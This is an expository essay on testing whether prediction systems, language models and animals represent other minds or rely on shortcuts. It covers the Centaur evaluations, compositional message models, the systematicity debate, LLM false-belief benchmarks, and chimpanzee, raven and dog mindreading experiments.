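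Oh and Gobet used 18 experiments from Psych-201 to compare models of different sizes. Size hardly mattered for predicting new people in familiar experiments. With suitable settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as their own 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur. The larger models were clearly better on the new experiments, where only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model not trained on Psych-101. A good score on new people is therefore weak evidence that a model generalizes broadly, even when the score covers 160 experiments.

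Da Pelo and colleagues question whether fine-tuning was needed for the new cover story. They gave five ordinary language models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, a description of how rewards work in the two-step task. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with Centaur's 0.51. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Da Pelo's team estimated probabilities by asking for each answer 150 times, while Binz and colleagues read them directly from the model. Still, the result suggests that general models can come close to Centaur's performance without training on millions of human choices.

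The most distant test comes from software engineering. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, took nine published studies in which people read computer code and then, for example, said what it would output or rated how readable it was. Psych-101 contains nothing like this. Centaur's negative log-likelihood was 1.63, against 1.85 for Llama, and it did better in seven of the nine studies. (Nearly half of the responses were readability ratings from a single study, so the overall average depends heavily on that one.)

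Lehmen and colleagues then removed the code, the task description, or the earlier trials and answers, and each time measured Centaur's lead over Llama in standard deviations.

| What the models could not read | Centaur's lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.17 |
| The code | 0.13 |
| The task description | 0.13 |
| Earlier trials and answers | 0.43 |

Centaur's lead over Llama more than doubled without people's earlier answers. It should have shrunk if it came from continuing patterns in those answers. Lehmen and colleagues take this as evidence that Centaur makes better use of the task and depends less on response habits than Llama does.

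A more mundane explanation for part of the result is that Centaur had already learned the answer format. Most answers in six of the studies were a single character, which is also common in Psych-101, whereas Llama has to infer the format from earlier answers. When the researchers removed all three kinds of information, Centaur's lead grew sharply, and familiarity with the format is almost the only thing that could have helped it there. The smaller leads without the code or the description are better evidence that Centaur uses content, but those differences are slight.

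Three of the nine studies used short pieces of code that programmers are known to misread. Centaur did better than Llama in one, about the same in another and slightly worse in the third. A system with a good general model of how people make mistakes should have outperformed Llama more consistently on code chosen to cause them.

### Telling a human model from a shortcut

The methods used on Centaur would also work on the clinic's response predictor. If it forecasts replies from a patient's record and the wording of the next text, the clinic could blank out the wording and measure how much accuracy drops. If accuracy hardly drops, the predictor has mostly learned who tends to reply, which a table with a row for each patient could also record. Because unfamiliar input such as a blanked-out text could itself lower accuracy, the clinic should instead compare the predictor with a second one trained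 on the records alone.

In a different test, free simulation, the clinic could let the predictor generate a year of replies, adding each simulated reply to the patient's record before the next reminder. If real patients stop answering after several reminders in one month, the simulated patients should too. A predictor that had only learned to expect patients to repeat their past behavior would have frequent repliers reply all year. Passing this test doesn't require breadth, though. The learning model that produced Namazova and colleagues' reversal data adapts to the swap with three parameters, but it can't predict anything about vaccination.

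Responses to a request that people cannot carry out are the hardest to predict with a shortcut. For example, the clinic could text patients asking them to reply from memory with a 30-digit code they saw the day before. Almost nobody would get it right, and the clinic's past data contain no such request. A predictor that had learned only that short, polite texts get more replies would forecast a normal response, while one that represented what patients can remember would forecast almost none. The clinic would need to test several limits of this kind, because a system may have learned the well-known fact that people forget long numbers without learning anything about how tired, busy or distracted they get.

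## Compositional structure: predicting new combinations of known parts

A new case can consist entirely of familiar parts, such as a guilt appeal from a dentist instead of the clinic. A system with compositional structure reuses what it has learned about each part. To test for this, researchers train a system on some combinations and score its predictions for the rest.

### Thirty-six messages from ten parts

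Suppose the clinic writes its texts from four openings, three senders and three requests, which makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible messages. To fill a response table, the clinic would have to send all 36. An additive model assumes instead that each part raises or lowers the response rate by a fixed amount, whatever it appears with:

response rate = baseline + opening + sender + request

The baseline is the rate for one reference message, a plain greeting from the clinic with a booking link. The model has one parameter for this baseline and one for each of the other three openings, two senders and two requests, for a total of 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 8.

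The clinic can estimate all eight from 12 well-chosen messages. Each cell in this table is one message and shows the request that goes with that opening and sender.

| Opening | From the clinic | From the patient's doctor | From an insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain greeting | Use a link | Reply YES | Phone |
| Names a date | Reply YES | Phone | Use a link |
| Mentions other patients | Phone | Use a link | Reply YES |
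| Frightening | Use a link | Reply YES | Phone |

Every opening appears once with each sender and once with each request, so the clinic can separate the effects of opening, sender and request. Twelve messages that all came from the clinic would be useless for predicting responses to messages from the doctor. Suppose the baseline rate is 8%, mentioning other patients adds 4 points, the doctor's name adds 3, and asking for a reply adds 2. The model then predicts a rate of 17% for a text with all three, which the clinic has never sent. It predicts rates for the other 23 untried messages the same way.

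The additive assumption fails when the effect of one part depends on another. Suppose a frightening opening adds 6 points when it comes from the patient's own doctor but subtracts 3 points when it comes from the clinic or the insurer, because patients take it for a scare tactic. The average effect over the three senders is zero, so a model fitted by ordinary least squares treats the opening as neutral. For a frightening text from the doctor with a booking link, it predicts 11.6%, but the true rate is 17%. The model also mispredicts other messages, because it attributes some of the frightening text's success to the doctor and the request to reply. Its prediction for the message in the previous paragraph rises from 17% to 19.4%.

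The clinic could add a number for each pairing of an opening with a sender. That takes (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 more parameters, for a total of 14, and 12 messages are too few to estimate them. If the clinic allows for every possible interaction, the model has 36 parameters, one per message, and is a response table again. Predicting new combinations from their parts only works if the parts have about the same effects in most combinations.

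### The argument from systematicity

In the 1980s, a dispute about neural networks, then known as connectionist models, turned on whether minds have compositional structure. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, asked readers to imagine learning English by memorizing an enormous phrase book. Someone who did this could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers are never like that. The argument runs as follows:

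1. Language is systematic. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John".
2. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so thought is systematic too.
3. Having a thought means being in a state that represents something, as connectionists agreed.
4. The only good explanation of systematic thought is that the states behind the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
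5. The states of a connectionist network have no such parts.
6. Therefore the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps at the lower level of the machinery that runs it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals. They thought it would be strange to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They called a mind made up of unrelated abilities "punctate". The clinic's response table is punctate in this sense, since the clinic can fill any row and leave the rest empty.

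The main connectionist reply was to reject step 5. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Chater and Oaksford pointed out that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the real point of disagreement. *Systematicity redux* presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a dilemma in which a network either can't explain systematicity, and so is an inadequate theory of the mind, or explains it by implementing a "language of thought", and so is no alternative to the theory it was meant to replace. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks that researchers had offered as answers, but says it is generally unclear whether they succeeded.

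The dilemma matters for theories of the human mind, but much less for whether a response predictor contains a human model. A network with reusable parts has compositional structure, whether or not those parts amount to a language of thought.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, tested whether a standard network can learn to combine known parts in new ways. They trained it on many small puzzles in which word meanings kept changing, so memorizing them did not help and the network had to learn how to combine them. In an article for ICREA, *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, Baroni gives the example of a network that has learned "twice", is given the new verb "to tiktok", and can immediately interpret "to tiktok twice".

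Lake and Baroni then gave people and networks a few examples of invented instructions and asked them to follow new ones. Their network did as well as the people. It was the only one of the seven models they considered that was both systematic and as flexible as people. The rule-based models were perfectly systematic but rigid. According to a New York University announcement by Devitt, the network also outperformed GPT-4.

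These results make step 5 hard to defend for networks in general. But Lake and Baroni's network combines words and represents nothing about anyone's beliefs or wants, so a system can have compositional structure without a human model.

### Parts of messages and parts of minds

The 36-message model has the same limitation. Its parts are openings, senders and requests, which are features of texts. A human model would need to combine parts that stand for states of the patient, such as beliefs and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) similarly distinguishes "associative" theory of mind, which links cues about mental states to behaviour, from "causal" theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour.

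The effect of a belief on what someone does depends on what they want. A patient who wants the vaccination and believes the clinic has open appointments will probably book one. A patient who wants it but believes there are none left will not, and neither will a patient who knows there are plenty but doesn't want it.

This also explains the effect of the frightening opening. A warning makes patients want the vaccination only if they believe it, and they believe their own doctor more readily than an insurer. A model that represented trust would therefore predict the interaction that the additive model missed. It would also predict that trust matters in situations outside the 36 messages, such as a warning about contaminated water.

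Another sign of mental-state structure is that one changed belief alters many predictions at once. Suppose a patient hears that criminals are sending fake texts about vaccinations. The predicted response to all 36 messages should fall, most of all for those with a link. But the patient wants the vaccination as much as before, so they should still accept if a nurse offers it in person, and they might phone the number on an old appointment letter. They may also warn their family about the texts. An intervening variable is a single inner state that many cues affect and many predictions depend on. A system with an intervening variable for this belief has to change only that state, while a system that combines only parts of messages would need new data on each situation.

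Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network with separate parts for beliefs and desires. It predicts which of 24 places, in six categories, a simulated pedestrian will visit. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. For each trip, the simulation picks a category, removes the places the pedestrian believes are closed, and chooses among the rest in proportion to the pedestrian's preferences. For example, if someone who divides their visits between four cafés 40:30:20:10 thinks the first has closed, they will go to the other three 50%, 33% and 17% of the time.

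The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from past trips, then predicts the destination using only those estimates and the path so far. When Doering and colleagues replaced the estimated preferences with a preference for a different type of activity, the predicted destinations shifted to places suited to that activity. Marking a place as closed in the estimated beliefs made the network less likely to predict it, though the effect was not simple.

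A similar network that did not have to base its predictions on the estimates was about as accurate, so ordinary accuracy did not show which network combined beliefs with desires. Both networks were also trained on the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, which nobody has for real people.

### What onlookers infer from a shared burrito

Data from real people are available for a related question, which is how onlookers work out what others want. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, assume that onlookers reason backwards from an action to the wants and circumstances that would have made it worthwhile. Their model treats two people as deciding together, and gives each action *a* a utility:

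U(a) = wᵥ · d · g(a) − wₑ · effort(a) − w_d · risk(a) · (1 − I)^γ

Here d is how much the pair want something, and g(a) is how fully the action achieves it. I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 to 1. The risk is how much the action, such as biting from the same burrito, exposes them to each other. The exponent γ controls how discomfort fades as intimacy grows, and the three w's are weights. If γ is 1 and the risk is 0.8, the discomfort before weighting is 0.72 for new colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1, and 0.08 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9.

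An onlooker should therefore draw different conclusions from one part of the formula depending on the others. If two colleagues bite from the same burrito, they probably wanted it badly or had no knife nearby. The same bite is weaker evidence of hunger in a couple. Chen and colleagues ran six experiments with 1,554 participants in the United States, who rated characters' desire or closeness, for example, before and after reading what the characters did. The participants' average judgments followed this pattern closely. A version of the model without the discomfort term inferred nearly the same desire whatever the relationship.

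Four of the experiments were about food, and the other two used stories about situations such as sharing lip balm, sleeping under one blanket or comparing salaries. Chen and colleagues fitted one set of utility weights to the food experiments and applied it unchanged to the other two. The correlation between predicted and actual average judgments was 0.977, compared with 0.988 for weights fitted directly to the non-food experiments.

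That is good evidence that the same few parts work with new content, but three things made the test easier. The researchers re-estimated the parameters that describe the observers, such as the noise in their ratings. A language model, Llama 3.3, listed the alternative actions and scored each one's effort and risk, so the judgment that sharing a hairbrush is more intimate than a handshake came from Llama rather than the formula. The new stories also had the same structure as the food stories, with a choice between giving something up, making an extra effort, and accepting more exposure.

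The participants were onlookers judging fictional people. The model captures how people interpret behaviour, and it may or may not describe how couples and colleagues actually make decisions about sharing food. If onlookers have a mistaken theory of why people share food, a model that reproduces the mistake will score just as well.

### False beliefs and language models

The test adapted for ToMnet was the false-belief test for children, in which someone moves a toy while its owner is out. To pass, a child has to combine what the owner believes with what the owner wants. In the best-known version, Sally wants her marble and wrongly believes it is still in the basket where she left it.

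Early results with language models were contradictory. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on 40 specially written false-belief tasks. But in 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such tasks could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate.

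Newer models do much better on altered stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models on new stories based on Ullman's principles, because his originals might have been in their training data. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini got most of them right, including one about a see-through shoebox with a misleading label.

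All four models did badly on two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is out. In the other, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. In both cases Adu should see the flower on returning to the room. GPT-5 got half marks for the bag story, and every other score was zero. Claude's summary of its reasoning about the suitcase described the story as "a classic false belief task", which suggests that Claude gave more weight to the familiar plot than to what Adu could see. The evidence is thin, though, because each alteration was tested with only one story. Both stories also end by stating that Adu doesn't know what happened in the room, which might mislead a hurried human reader too.

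A more serious weakness appears when a model has to use a belief to predict an action. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 short stories that language models generated and human annotators approved. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps are mouldy, but the can is closed. The researchers asked models whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Guessing would be right half the time. An updated version of the study includes models from 2025.

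| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores well below 50% mean that a model tended to judge Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about the person's knowledge back into the prompt, its accuracy at predicting actions rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same gap in Llama-3.1-8B, which was right about what people knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their actions correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting actions to 63.2%.

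A system with a human model should use what Mary believes to predict what she will do. These models could evidently work out what she believed, but often did not use it this way.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested for consistency directly. GPT-4o came close to human judgments in a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions of actions often did not fit the mental states it inferred.

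GPT-5 did better in a test where it had to make characters believe certain things. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do this by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. The study combined 24 basic goals into larger ones, such as giving one character a true belief and another a false one, and set each goal in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. This is strong evidence that it can recombine beliefs in new ways. But its success varied more between settings than people's did, even though the goals were the same. All these studies used older models, so the leading models of late 2026 may be more consistent.

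Doing well on such tests also differs from predicting how people would do on them. Adults who know where an object is tend to let that knowledge affect their estimate of where someone else will look for it. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes an experiment in which GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave the logically correct container a probability of about 100%. A model that simulated human onlookers would have to reproduce the bias.

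*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two small language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in which probes of the models' internal states could separately read off what a character believed and what was true. The models therefore distinguished the two internally, but a successful probe does not show that they used the distinction.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-14B solves false-belief stories. Sahin and colleagues found components in the network's middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared in stories about outdated photographs, which involve nobody's point of view, and even in tasks that used no natural language. The network could still have a human model, because a general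 mechanism for outdated representations represents a character's belief when the network applies it to that character. Sahin and colleagues also leave open whether the network has other machinery specific to beliefs. But a network could answer many false-belief questions with the general mechanism alone, without representing how beliefs differ from photographs, for example that people act on their beliefs.

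## Reading behaviour or reading minds: the dispute about animals

Psychologists who study animals have argued for decades about whether a creature could predict others well without representing anything about their minds. David Premack and Guy Woodruff started the argument in 1978 by asking whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. The review *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* reports that it was clear by 1997 that apes could predict others from behavioural cues. Researchers disagreed about whether the apes also understood the mental states behind the behaviour.

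In this literature, a mindreader is an animal that predicts others' behaviour using information about their mental states. A behaviour reader uses only what it can observe, such as where others are and which way they face. Most of the dispute is about seeing, which is a simpler mental state than belief.

In the best-known experiments, published in 2000 and 2001, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for food. Dominant chimpanzees don't let subordinates take food, so a subordinate avoids anything it expects the dominant to go for. The researchers hid food where the subordinate could see it, and varied whether the dominant could see it or had watched them hide it. Subordinates tended to avoid food the dominant had seen and take food it hadn't. *Animal mindreading* (2014), by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, recounts that subordinates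 also did better when the researchers replaced a dominant that had watched them hide the food with one that hadn't.

Call and Tomasello, quoted in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, later answered Premack and Woodruff's question by saying that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense but probably do not understand false beliefs. Sceptics led by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli had a simpler explanation of the food experiments. A subordinate might have learned only that dominants go after food in their direct line of gaze, with nothing between their eyes and the food.

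### One inner state in place of thirty links

The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed a way to tell mind reading from behaviour reading, and summarized it in a commentary published with Heyes's *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998). On this view, an animal reads a mental state if it has an intervening variable for that state, which links many signs to many predictions. Heyes compares such a variable to thirst. Going without water, eating dry food and being injected with salt solution all make an animal thirsty, and a thirsty animal works harder for water, drinks more and puts up with a bitter taste.

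Suppose a chimpanzee recognizes five signs that a rival knows where some food is, such as the rival having hidden the food or watched another chimpanzee hide it. Suppose it can also react in six ways, such as leaving the food until later or not calling out about it. If it learned each reaction to each sign separately, it would need 5 × 6 = 30 links. With one inner state in between, it would need one link from each sign to the state and one from the state to each reaction, or 5 + 6 = 11.

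When the animal learns a sixth sign, the inner state also reduces the number of new links it needs from six to one. An animal with this state that learns the sign through one reaction should therefore produce the other five without further training. This is why Whiten wants tests to vary the reactions as well as the signs. An animal that responds correctly to several signs, but always with the same reaction, may have learned only a few simple rules.

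An inner state can reduce the number of links needed between signs and reactions, but this is not itself evidence that an animal has one. With two signs and two reactions, four links are needed with or without the inner state. Clatterbuck, in *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, notes that statistical criteria for choosing between models show the advantages of intervening variables but do not give a way to test for them. The inner state might also stand for something other than the rival's mental state. "The food is in the rival's line of gaze" would reduce the number of links as much as "the rival sees the food".

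Two of the leading sceptics, Derek Penn and Povinelli, use a definition close to Whiten's. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, writes it as

ms = f(cs)

Here cs is the other animal's cognitive state, such as whether it sees the food, and ms is a variable inside the mindreader that carries information about cs. Changes in ms have to track changes in cs generally reliably, and the mindreader has to be able to use the former to infer the latter. Penn and Povinelli say that an animal meets this definition if it can group together behaviours that look different but result from the same mental state, even without any idea of what a mental state is.

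### The logical problem

Although the sceptics set a fairly modest standard, they argue that the usual experiments cannot show that any animal meets it. Philosophers call their argument the logical problem:

1. No animal can observe another's mental state directly, so a mindreader must infer it from something observable.
2. To pass a test, a mindreader must know that the observable situation leads to a mental state and that the mental state leads to a certain behaviour.
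3. An animal that knows both of these things also knows that the situation leads to the behaviour.
4. An animal that knew only this direct rule, and nothing about the mental state, would make the same choice in the test.
5. Therefore, passing the test is no evidence that an animal represents mental states.

Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk concluded that the usual experiments "cannot add a single bit of evidence" specifically for mindreading.

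The direct rules are harder to write than this suggests. Povinelli and Vonk proposed that a chimpanzee could expect a rival to go after food if the rival was present and facing the food when someone put it down. *The Behaviour Reading Demon*, a set of lecture slides, points out that this rule fails in one of Hare's conditions, where the dominant saw the food put down but did not see the experimenter move it. The rule would need a clause about where the food was last placed, and perhaps others for food that smells strongly or has a trail of grapes leading to it. A sceptic can always add another clause, but a theory that can be adjusted to fit any result does not predict much.

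### Is the problem special to animals?

Halina's main reply is that the same argument would undermine the evidence for anything unobservable. The philosopher Carl Hempel described the general form of this argument in 1958. If a theory about unobservable things reliably connects one observation with another, scientists could replace it with a law that connects the observations directly. Hempel did not think scientists should therefore do without theories, and Halina thinks the same about mindreading.

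In Halina's view, psychologists can collect evidence for mindreading as other scientists do, with two methods that John Stuart Mill described. The method of difference changes one factor and keeps everything else the same. It isn't enough here, because nobody can change what a rival sees without also changing something observable, such as the position of a barrier. Psychologists therefore also need the method of agreement, which keeps the mental state the same and changes everything else. Chimpanzees treat people and other chimpanzees as unable to see an object if they are facing away from it, have their eyes closed or are behind an opaque barrier. If not seeing is the only thing these cases have in common, it is probably what the chimpanzees respond to.

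These methods can also provide evidence against mindreading. In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that chimpanzees mostly failed to distinguish people who could see them from people who couldn't, and most researchers accepted the negative conclusion. They changed their minds after later experiments, including one from 2004 in which chimpanzees begged from one person at a time, so they didn't need hundreds of training trials to learn to choose between two people.

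Halina's reply counters the claim that no experiment could provide evidence of mind reading, but it doesn't address every specific behaviour-reading rule. The philosopher Robert Lurz argues that the cases do share an observable feature, namely whether there is a direct line of gaze. Halina agrees that a common cue would undermine the evidence but denies that one exists. Who is right depends partly on whether a line of gaze is one cue or a combination of several, such as open eyes, the direction of the head and the absence of a barrier.

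Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, thinks the two sides really disagree about what it takes to represent something. People recognize cows by how they look, sound and smell. A horse in a good cow costume, with recorded moos and a smell of manure, would fool them, but we don't conclude that they lack the concept of a cow and represent only cow-like sights, sounds and smells. Sceptics about animal mind-reading need to explain why the concept of seeing should be treated differently from the concept of a cow.

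Buckner's own test, adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, is based on how a representation changes with learning. If a chimpanzee keeps learning new cues to what others see, and relies less on cues that mislead it, its inner state represents seeing, because that is what it is getting better at tracking. Buckner also considers what the animal needs. A subordinate wants to avoid a beating, and the dominant's line of gaze matters only because it is evidence of what the dominant sees. The same reasoning doesn't always favour the richer interpretation. Chimpanzees choose stone tools of suitable weight, but they may represent only the effort of lifting them, since effort matters to them for its own sake.

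### Parsimony and the two-task test

Both sides claim that their explanation is simpler. Supporters of mindreading say that one ability explains many results, whereas behaviour reading needs a separate rule for each. Sceptics say that behaviour reading leaves out an unnecessary step. In *Snipping or Editing?* (2016), the philosopher Kristin Andrews discusses fellow philosopher Elliott Sober's attempt to turn this disagreement into an experiment.

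Sober proposes combining two tasks in which chimpanzees steal food from a person. In one they can reach through an opaque or a transparent tunnel, and in the other they can use a quiet or a noisy trapdoor. Chimpanzees had already shown strong preferences for the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor. Sober expects a behaviour reader to have learned these as two unrelated habits, whereas a mindreader's choices should be connected because both depend on whether the person will notice. If 70% of chimpanzees choose the opaque tunnel, 70% choose the quiet trapdoor and the choices are unrelated, 49% will choose both. A clearly higher figure would suggest a common cause.

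Andrews objects that the common cause need not be an idea about minds. A behaviour reader could group sights and sounds under "detection", in the sense that litmus paper detects acid. A chimpanzee that had often lost food after making a noise or sitting in the open might well do this. A correlation between the tasks would also be hard to see if 95% of chimpanzees made the right choice in each, because about 90% would then get both right even if the two choices were unrelated.

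### Heyes's doubts and the goggles test

Heyes has been sceptical for different reasons. Heyes's 1998 survey of studies of imitation, self-recognition, deception and other abilities found that chance or simpler mental processes could explain all the supposed evidence for mindreading in primates. By 2014 Heyes thought the field's methods had got worse.

A 1990 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues shows how a transfer test can mislead. A chimpanzee had to find food under one of four cups. One trainer had watched someone hide it and pointed to the right cup, while another had been out of the room and pointed to a wrong one. Two chimpanzees learned to follow the trainer who had watched. In the transfer test, both trainers stayed in the room, but one had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees more often followed the trainer without the bag. But in the first five trials they did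 no better than chance, so they had probably learned to favor that trainer during the test.

Heyes also doubts that responding correctly to a new sign is enough to show an intervening variable. The new sign may look like an old one, or the animal may often have seen the two together. A rival that hides food is likely to glance at the hiding place too, so a chimpanzee could learn to respond to glancing as it does to hiding, without any idea of what the rival knows.

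Basic processes such as attention may also produce behaviour that looks like mindreading. In one experiment, human adults counted dots on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower and less accurate when a human figure in the room could see fewer dots than they could, as if they couldn't help taking the figure's point of view. But a later experiment found the same effect with an arrow in place of the figure, so the figure may simply have directed people's attention to one side.

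To make such explanations less likely, Heyes proposed the goggles test in 1998:

1. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque. From a distance they differ only in the colour of their rims. The chimpanzee never sees anyone else wear them.
2. In a cup task like the one from 1990, it learns to follow the trainer who watched someone hide the food.
3. Both trainers then stay in the room while someone hides the food, one in the see-through goggles and the other in the opaque ones. The researchers do not consistently reward either choice, so the chimpanzee cannot learn the answer during the test.

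A chimpanzee that follows the trainer in the see-through goggles must be relying on the colour of the rims, and it can learn what the colours mean only by wearing the goggles itself. Whiten calls this use of its own experience "experience projection", and warns that failing the test would not rule out other kinds of mindreading.

Passing the goggles test would not settle the dispute either. Andrews points out that the chimpanzee might have learned that anyone wearing the opaque goggles can't do things, rather than that they can't see. Lurz suggests that a simple concept of opacity would be enough to pass. Heyes replies that these are only possibilities until somebody finds independent evidence that animals think this way.

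Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, summarize the versions researchers have since tried. Infants aged 18 months who had worn a blindfold that looked opaque but was see-through were more likely than other infants to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult. Chimpanzees preferred to steal food from under a lid they knew was opaque from the experimenter's side, but similar knowledge did not affect whether they followed someone's gaze.

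### Ravens and the peephole

Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, applied the idea to ravens, using a peephole instead of goggles. (Buckner is the philosopher who compared the problem to recognizing cows.) Ravens hide food and steal from one another, and they hide food differently when another raven is watching.

The researchers used two rooms separated by a wooden wall. The wall had two windows with wooden covers, and each cover had a peephole two centimetres wide. A raven received food in one room under three conditions:

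| Condition | Window covers | Peepholes | The other room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Open | Closed | Another raven, seen and heard |
| Non-observed | Closed | Closed | Another raven, heard but not seen |
| Peephole | Closed | One open | No raven, only recorded sounds of one |

Before the peephole trials, each raven learned to use the hole to find hidden food. A person in the other room called it to the hole, hid a piece of cheese while it watched, and then let it in to search. The raven had to find the cheese within 30 seconds twice in a row on two consecutive days. One of the ten ravens was afraid of the peepholes, so the researchers tested nine. These birds had used the hole only to watch someone else hide food that they could then take. They had never hidden food near an open peephole or met another raven behind one.

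Each raven had eight trials in the first two conditions and two in the peephole condition. The main measures were how long the raven took to finish hiding food and how often it came back to improve a hiding place. Ravens finish faster and come back less often when watched, probably because touching a hiding place reveals where it is.

In the peephole condition the ravens behaved as if a rival might be watching. They finished faster than in the non-observed condition (p = 0.012) and made fewer improvements (p = 0.024), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect. Neither measure differed significantly from the observed condition (p = 0.08 and p = 0.94). The ravens went back to look at their hiding places about equally often in all three conditions, so they were not simply nervous.

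The ravens apparently applied what they learned from looking through a hole to the possibility of someone looking at them. They could not have relied on a rule about gaze, because they had no other raven's gaze to follow.

The experiment tested only nine birds, though, so the lack of a significant difference from the observed condition is weak evidence that the ravens treated the two conditions alike. It also had no trials that combined recorded sounds with closed peepholes, so the recordings might have had some effect. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that strange sounds should have made the birds cautious in general, which did not happen.

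Andrews's objection to the goggles test also applies here. A raven with no idea of seeing might still have learned that an open hole allows whoever is on the other side to find food. Lonardo and colleagues cite a 2020 critique, which Povinelli co-wrote, as suggesting that ravens may reason about observable things rather than minds.

The ravens seem to have understood that someone might see them through an open peephole, but not which parts of the room that person could see. With only one peephole open, part of the room was out of view, and a bird that understood this should have hidden its food there. The ravens made an average of 2.78 hiding places out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.297). Bugnyar and colleagues note that nobody knows how well human adults would do at this.

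### Dogs and the two tunnels

Lonardo and colleagues gave dogs a similar problem and got a negative result. They used two tunnels, one blue and one yellow, with a transparent screen inside one and an opaque screen inside the other. The dogs first learned from close up which tunnel had which screen. When an experimenter then made chopping sounds out of sight, 23 of the 32 dogs in the first experiment went first to the tunnel they could see through, so they evidently remembered the screens when they could no longer see them.

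In the test, the experimenter looked into one of the tunnels towards a bucket that might contain food. The dogs looked first to that side in 60% of trials, more than chance. But whether the experimenter could see through the tunnel did not affect where the dogs looked, and did not significantly affect which bucket they approached.

A second experiment gave 60 other dogs a reason to consider what the experimenter could see. The experimenter forbade them to eat two treats, one at the end of each tunnel, and then hid behind a curtain between the tunnels. A dog that took the experimenter's point of view should have stolen the treat behind the opaque screen first. The dogs showed no such preference, although they hesitated longer when the experimenter was in the room than when she had left.

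The dogs may have had too little reason to choose carefully, since the experimenter did nothing when they stole and most took both treats. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with earlier studies, in which dogs responded to whether a person's eyes were open, whether the person faced them and whether a visible barrier was in the way. Here the dogs failed when those familiar cues were missing and they had to rely on what they themselves had seen.

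### Novelty without shared cues

An animal's prediction is strong evidence that it uses more than learned cues only when the new case shares no observable cue with the cases it learned from. Every test must include some cue, since a raven, for example, has to notice that the peephole is open. But that cue must never have accompanied the behaviour the animal needs to predict, so that the animal can connect the two only through something it learned in another way.

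A test that only keeps a case out of training is much less demanding. A dog that had learned about open and closed eyes from ten people would probably do well with an eleventh, who was held out of training, but this would show only that the dog recognized the same cue on a new face.

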